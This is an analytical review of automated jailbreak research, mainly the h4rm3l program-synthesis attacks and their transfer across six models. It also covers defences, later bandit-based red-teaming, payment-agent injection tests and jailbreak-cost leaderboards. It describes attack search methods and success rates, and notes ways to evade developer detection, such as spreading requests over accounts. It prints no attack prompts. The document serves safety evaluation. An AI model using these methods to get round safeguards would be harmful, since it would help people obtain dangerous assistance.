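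Comparing programs from the same search and iteration would address some of these explanations. A better experiment would remove one primitive at a time from successful long programs and test each shortened version on the same requests. If the ASR usually fell, the combination of primitives would explain their success.

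## Whether each model needs its own attacks, and what later red-teaming adds

Doumbouya and colleagues conclude that a thorough safety test needs attacks made for the model being tested, because the programs that worked best on one model often failed on others. The evidence is a benchmark of six models from 2024.

### The six-model benchmark

The benchmark has 83 entries: the unaltered request, the 22 starting examples, and the ten highest-scoring programs from each of the six searches. Doumbouya and colleagues tried every entry on 50 AdvBench requests against all six models, so they also tested each program from a search on the five models it was not made for.

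The highest ASRs were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B, 88% on GPT-3.5, 82% on Claude 3 Haiku, 74% on Llama-3-8B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The table splits the results by where the best attack came from.

| Target model | Best program made for it | Best program made for another model | Best starting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 64% | 40% |
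| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 54% | 28% |

On three of the six models, the top result came from a program made for a different model. These programs beat the best of the model's own by small margins of one request in 50 on GPT-4o, two on Claude 3 Sonnet and four on GPT-3.5. The comparison also favours programs made for other models, because each model has 50 of those and only ten of its own.

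### How well the programs transfer

Averages over ten programs vary less than single results. The paper doesn't print these averages, but they can be computed from the full table in the preprint. Each row below gives the average ASR of the ten programs made for one model.

| Made for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Haiku | Sonnet | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **69%** | 29% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
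| GPT-4o | 46% | **80%** | 17% | 4% | 40% | 5% |
| Haiku | 67% | 52% | **60%** | 9% | 20% | 19% |
| Sonnet | 72% | 74% | 46% | **28%** | 1% | 11% |
| Llama-3-70B | 20% | 78% | 3% | 2% | **71%** | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 49% | 16% | 11% | 34% | **54%** |

Overall, programs succeeded on 60% of requests to the model they were made for and 27% of requests to the other models. The two Llama models show the need for targeted attacks most clearly. Programs made for Llama-3-70B averaged 71% on that model but 1% on Llama-3-8B, while programs made for Llama-3-8B averaged 54% on it. A tester who had only the ten Llama-3-70B programs would therefore wrongly think Llama-3-8B was nearly immune. Similarly, programs made for GPT-4o averaged 4% on Claude 3 Sonnet, while those made for Sonnet averaged 28%.

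But some programs found by searching against one model worked as well on another as programs found against that other model. On GPT-4o, programs found against Llama-3-70B had an average success rate of 78%, compared with 80% for those found against GPT-4o. On GPT-3.5, programs found against Sonnet did slightly better than those found against GPT-3.5. Only two of the ten programs that reached at least 80% on GPT-3.5 came from the search against it.

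Whether a tester needs targeted attacks depends on what they want to show. A mixed pool of borrowed programs is often enough to show that a model has a weakness, since the best of them scored at least 44% on every model. But a low score doesn't establish that a model is robust, because the attacks may have been designed for other targets.

Doumbouya and colleagues also describe two patterns of transfer, which the averages only partly support. They write that the top programs for any model transferred well to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but programs found for GPT-3.5 averaged 29% success on GPT-4o, and those found for Llama-3-70B averaged 20% on GPT-3.5. They also found some transfer between models from the same developer, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was much stronger in one direction. Programs found for Sonnet averaged 46% on Haiku, while those found for Haiku averaged 9% on Sonnet.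 In all three same-developer pairs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Llama), programs transferred better from the model that was harder to attack to the easier one, partly because more attacks of any origin succeed on an easier model.

### How much of this is the luck of one search

Each row of the table comes from a single search. The preprint also reports how the top programs from the other GPT-4o searches performed on all six models, which gives a rough check on how much the choice of search matters. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the ten programs found with ASR Rewarded averaged 4%, those found with Offspring ASR Rewarded 12%, and those found with Random 19%, although all three searches had the same target and primitives. If GPT-4o's row had come from the Random search, the gap to Sonnet's own programs would have been nine points instead of 25.

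One of those Random programs also scored 46% on Claude 3 Sonnet and another scored 90% on GPT-3.5, both higher than any result for the same model in the main benchmark.

Doumbouya and colleagues give a second argument for targeted attacks. When they plotted programs by the similarity of their source code, programs made for the same model tended to cluster, and the mix of primitives in the best programs differed between targets. But programs from one search resemble each other because the model writing them keeps imitating earlier ones. In the plot of the GPT-4o searches, programs also cluster by search method, even though every search had the same target. Clusters would therefore probably appear even if the target made no difference. Running two independent searches against each model would separate the effect of the target from the effect of the search.

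The benchmark also can't distinguish the benefit of writing attacks for a particular model from the benefit of choosing them for it. The ten programs in each row were the ones that scored highest against the model their search targeted. The roughly 1,900 other programs from the GPT-4o search may include some that work well on Sonnet but did worse on GPT-4o. Re-scoring an old pool on a new model might find them without generating new programs. A useful experiment would compare the best programs from a new search with the best from a re-scored pool, using the same number of target queries for each.

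### The stated margins over known attacks

The paper says that the synthesized attacks "substantially outperform" the best existing ones on every target model, and it gives a margin for each model. The margins match the table for four models: 42 points for each Claude model, 32 for Llama-3-70B and 46 for Llama-3-8B.

The other two margins in the text don't match the table. For GPT-3.5, the text gives 10 points, but the table gives 4 (88% against 84%). For GPT-4o, the text gives 50 points, but the table gives 26 (94% against 68%). The final version repeats the same margins in its text, and its table still has 84% and 88% for GPT-3.5.

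One possible explanation is that Doumbouya and colleagues left out the five starting attacks they wrote themselves. But that would raise the GPT-4o margin to 64 points, not 50, and leave GPT-3.5 at 4. The stated 46 points for Llama-3-8B would also no longer match, because that is the lead over one of those attacks. The text may instead date from an earlier set of results.

The correction matters most for GPT-3.5. None of the ten programs retested from the GPT-3.5 search beat the best starting example. The 4-point lead on that model comes from a program made for Claude 3 Haiku, and chance could easily explain it, because it compares the best of 60 programs with the best of 22. On each of the other five models, the best program made for that model beat every starting example by at least 24 points, which is much less likely to be chance.

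### Anthropic noticed

Doumbouya and colleagues say their benchmark results for Claude are not comparable with those for the other four models. Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful content that the searches produced and applied additional safety filters to the researchers' account. The researchers ran the benchmark afterwards, so it measured Claude with those filters.

The paper doesn't describe the filters, so outsiders can't estimate their effect precisely. Llama-3-8B offers a crude comparison, because it and Claude 3 Sonnet were the two hardest targets during the searches. On the retest, Llama-3-8B's programs averaged 54% and Sonnet's 28%. The filters may explain some of that difference, but the five-request scores could also have overstated the programs' success by different amounts for the two models.

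Comparisons within a Claude column are more reliable, because every program in it was tested on an account with added filters. But if Anthropic designed those filters around the traffic it had seen, they would have affected the programs made for Claude most and made targeted attacks look less valuable than they were.

The episode also shows that a developer can detect this kind of search. A search sends thousands of strange requests from one account, many of them variations on each other, and whoever runs the model can see the harmful replies. An attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, but that would cost more. A developer can't detect a search on an open-weight model like Llama if the attacker runs the model privately.

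### Defences in the preprint

The preprint tested four defences, though only against seven existing attacks and none of the synthesized ones.

The first defense looked for prompts with unusual perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It worked against only one attack, because the perplexity of the others was no more unusual than that of ordinary prompts. The second used GPT-3.5 to rephrase each prompt and keep only the underlying instruction. The third, retokenization, split words into different fragments from those the model normally reads. Combining rephrasing with retokenization worked best.

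On GPT-3.5, the seven attacks had an average success rate of 51% without a defence, 28% with rephrasing, 53% with retokenization and 25% with both, based on the individual results in the preprint. Retokenization alone raised one attack's success rate from 24% to 100%. Rephrasing also increased harmful answers to unaltered requests from 24% to 34%. Some of the improvement from the defences, especially on open-weight models, came from unclear replies rather than refusals.

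For the fourth defence, Doumbouya and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples, half of them rewritten by 15 attack programs. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 63% of unaltered requests, against 2% for Meta's own chat version. They blame the rewritten prompts, but they report no model trained on the same examples without the rewriting. They also appear to have started from the base model, which lacks Meta's safety training. The test therefore shows that this training setup failed, but not that training on attacks is harmful.

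None of this shows how well the defences would work against h4rm3l itself. The search needs only prompts and replies, so an attacker could run it against a model with the defence switched on, and it would adapt its programs to both the model and the defence.

### A stronger test of learned selection

The h4rm3l experiments left open whether a bandit chooses better than chance. Zymet, Luo and colleagues tested a similar question at a larger scale in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). In their system, an attacker model writes each attack from one harmful request and at least one jailbreak tactic, drawn from a public collection of about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics. The baseline, an earlier system called WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random.

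The new system uses a contextual bandit, which learns from the features of each option and so can apply a result to similar options that it has never tried. In each trial it does the following:

1. Draw 500 random combinations of request and tactic.
2. Use a small neural network to predict each one's chance of success, with a wider distribution for unfamiliar combinations.
3. Draw a value from each distribution and take the combination with the highest.
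4. Have the attacker model write the attack, send it to the target, and train the network on the judge's verdict.

This is full Thompson sampling, which h4rm3l's printed algorithm only approximates. The system also blocks any combination that has already succeeded, so it can't inflate its score by repeating one.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per setting against three open-weight models. They used one bandit tuned to explore and one tuned to exploit.

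| Target model | Random combination | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The exploiting bandit's successful attacks resembled each other more than those of the random-combination baseline. The exploring bandit mostly avoided this loss of variety. On Llama-3-70B, it found 77% more successful attacks than the baseline, and the average similarity among its attacks was almost the same as among the baseline's.

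This is much stronger evidence for learned selection than h4rm3l provides. The rates count every trial instead of a few top programs, the bandit had the higher rate on all three models at both settings, and with 10,000 trials the sampling error is about one percentage point. The random baseline is also a cleaner comparison because it involves no learning, whereas h4rm3l's Random rule still draws from a pool that keeps improving. The table gives only one result per setting, but this matters less because the differences are large.

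However, the bandit chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its ASR by favouring requests that the target answers more readily. Zymet and colleagues found that the exploiting bandit narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics, which suggests that this happened. In h4rm3l, each program gets a random draw of requests, so it can't favour easier ones. Llama Guard 2 was also the judge for both training and scoring the bandit, so some of the gain could come from exploiting judge errors.

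A second experiment, on the 400 requests of the HarmBench benchmark, removed both problems by letting the bandit choose only the tactic and using a different judge to score the replies. The bandit succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral-7B and 93% against Llama-3-70B, where the best earlier method in the comparison had 67%. But as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out, the system had up to 150 attempts per request after 10,000 training trials, and the figures for the other methods came from earlier publications. The comparison also leaves out the random-combination baseline, which might have done nearly as well with that many attempts.

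The study therefore supports learned selection in general, but not h4rm3l's particular rules, which learn about each example separately and from much less data. Shukla and colleagues, who use a bandit to choose among known jailbreak attacks, also report high success rates on open-weight models.

### Transfer in later work

Zymet and colleagues also moved trained bandits from one model to another without retraining. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B reached 18% on Llama-3-70B when tuned to explore and 25% when tuned to exploit, against 9% for random combination. A bandit trained on Llama-3-70B reached 31% and 56% on Mistral-7B, against 25% for random combination.

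This looks more optimistic than the h4rm3l benchmark, but the two tested different kinds of transfer. Doumbouya and colleagues transferred finished programs, while Zymet and colleagues transferred a learned preference for certain kinds of request and tactic, and the attacker model wrote new attacks each time. Knowledge of which requests and tactics tend to work may transfer even when a specific attack doesn't.

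Newer evidence on finished attacks is consistent with h4rm3l's results. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed the same attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents to see which would make unauthorized payments. In the levels where the agent's instructions did not tell it to comply, 73 multi-message attacks beat at least one model. Of these, 33 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. All ten successful single-message attacks beat only one model. On average, an attack that beat one model had about a 6% chance of beating any given other model. Payment agents are a narrow setting, and attacks in the same benchmark transferred far more readily when success required only that the agent request the payment.

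Both studies replayed fixed attacks, which avoids a possible bias in open contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public red-teaming competition, notes that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make transfer look higher than it is.

### Tests of newer models

All six models in the h4rm3l benchmark are now obsolete, and its scores are weak evidence about current systems. Later tests suggest that the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak, but that large differences between developers remain.

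In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested. For some models, though, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant on average, so Davies inferred that the gains come from deliberate work on safeguards.

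FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later measured the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. In July, it tested four leading models under identical conditions for reliable jailbreaks that would get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

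Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put this at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be compared with h4rm3l's ASRs, because the requests, attacks and judging all differ. Even when the rate per attempt is low, a persistent attacker may succeed. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give about even odds of at least one success in 50 tries, unless the developer noticed and stepped in first, as Anthropic did with h4rm3l.
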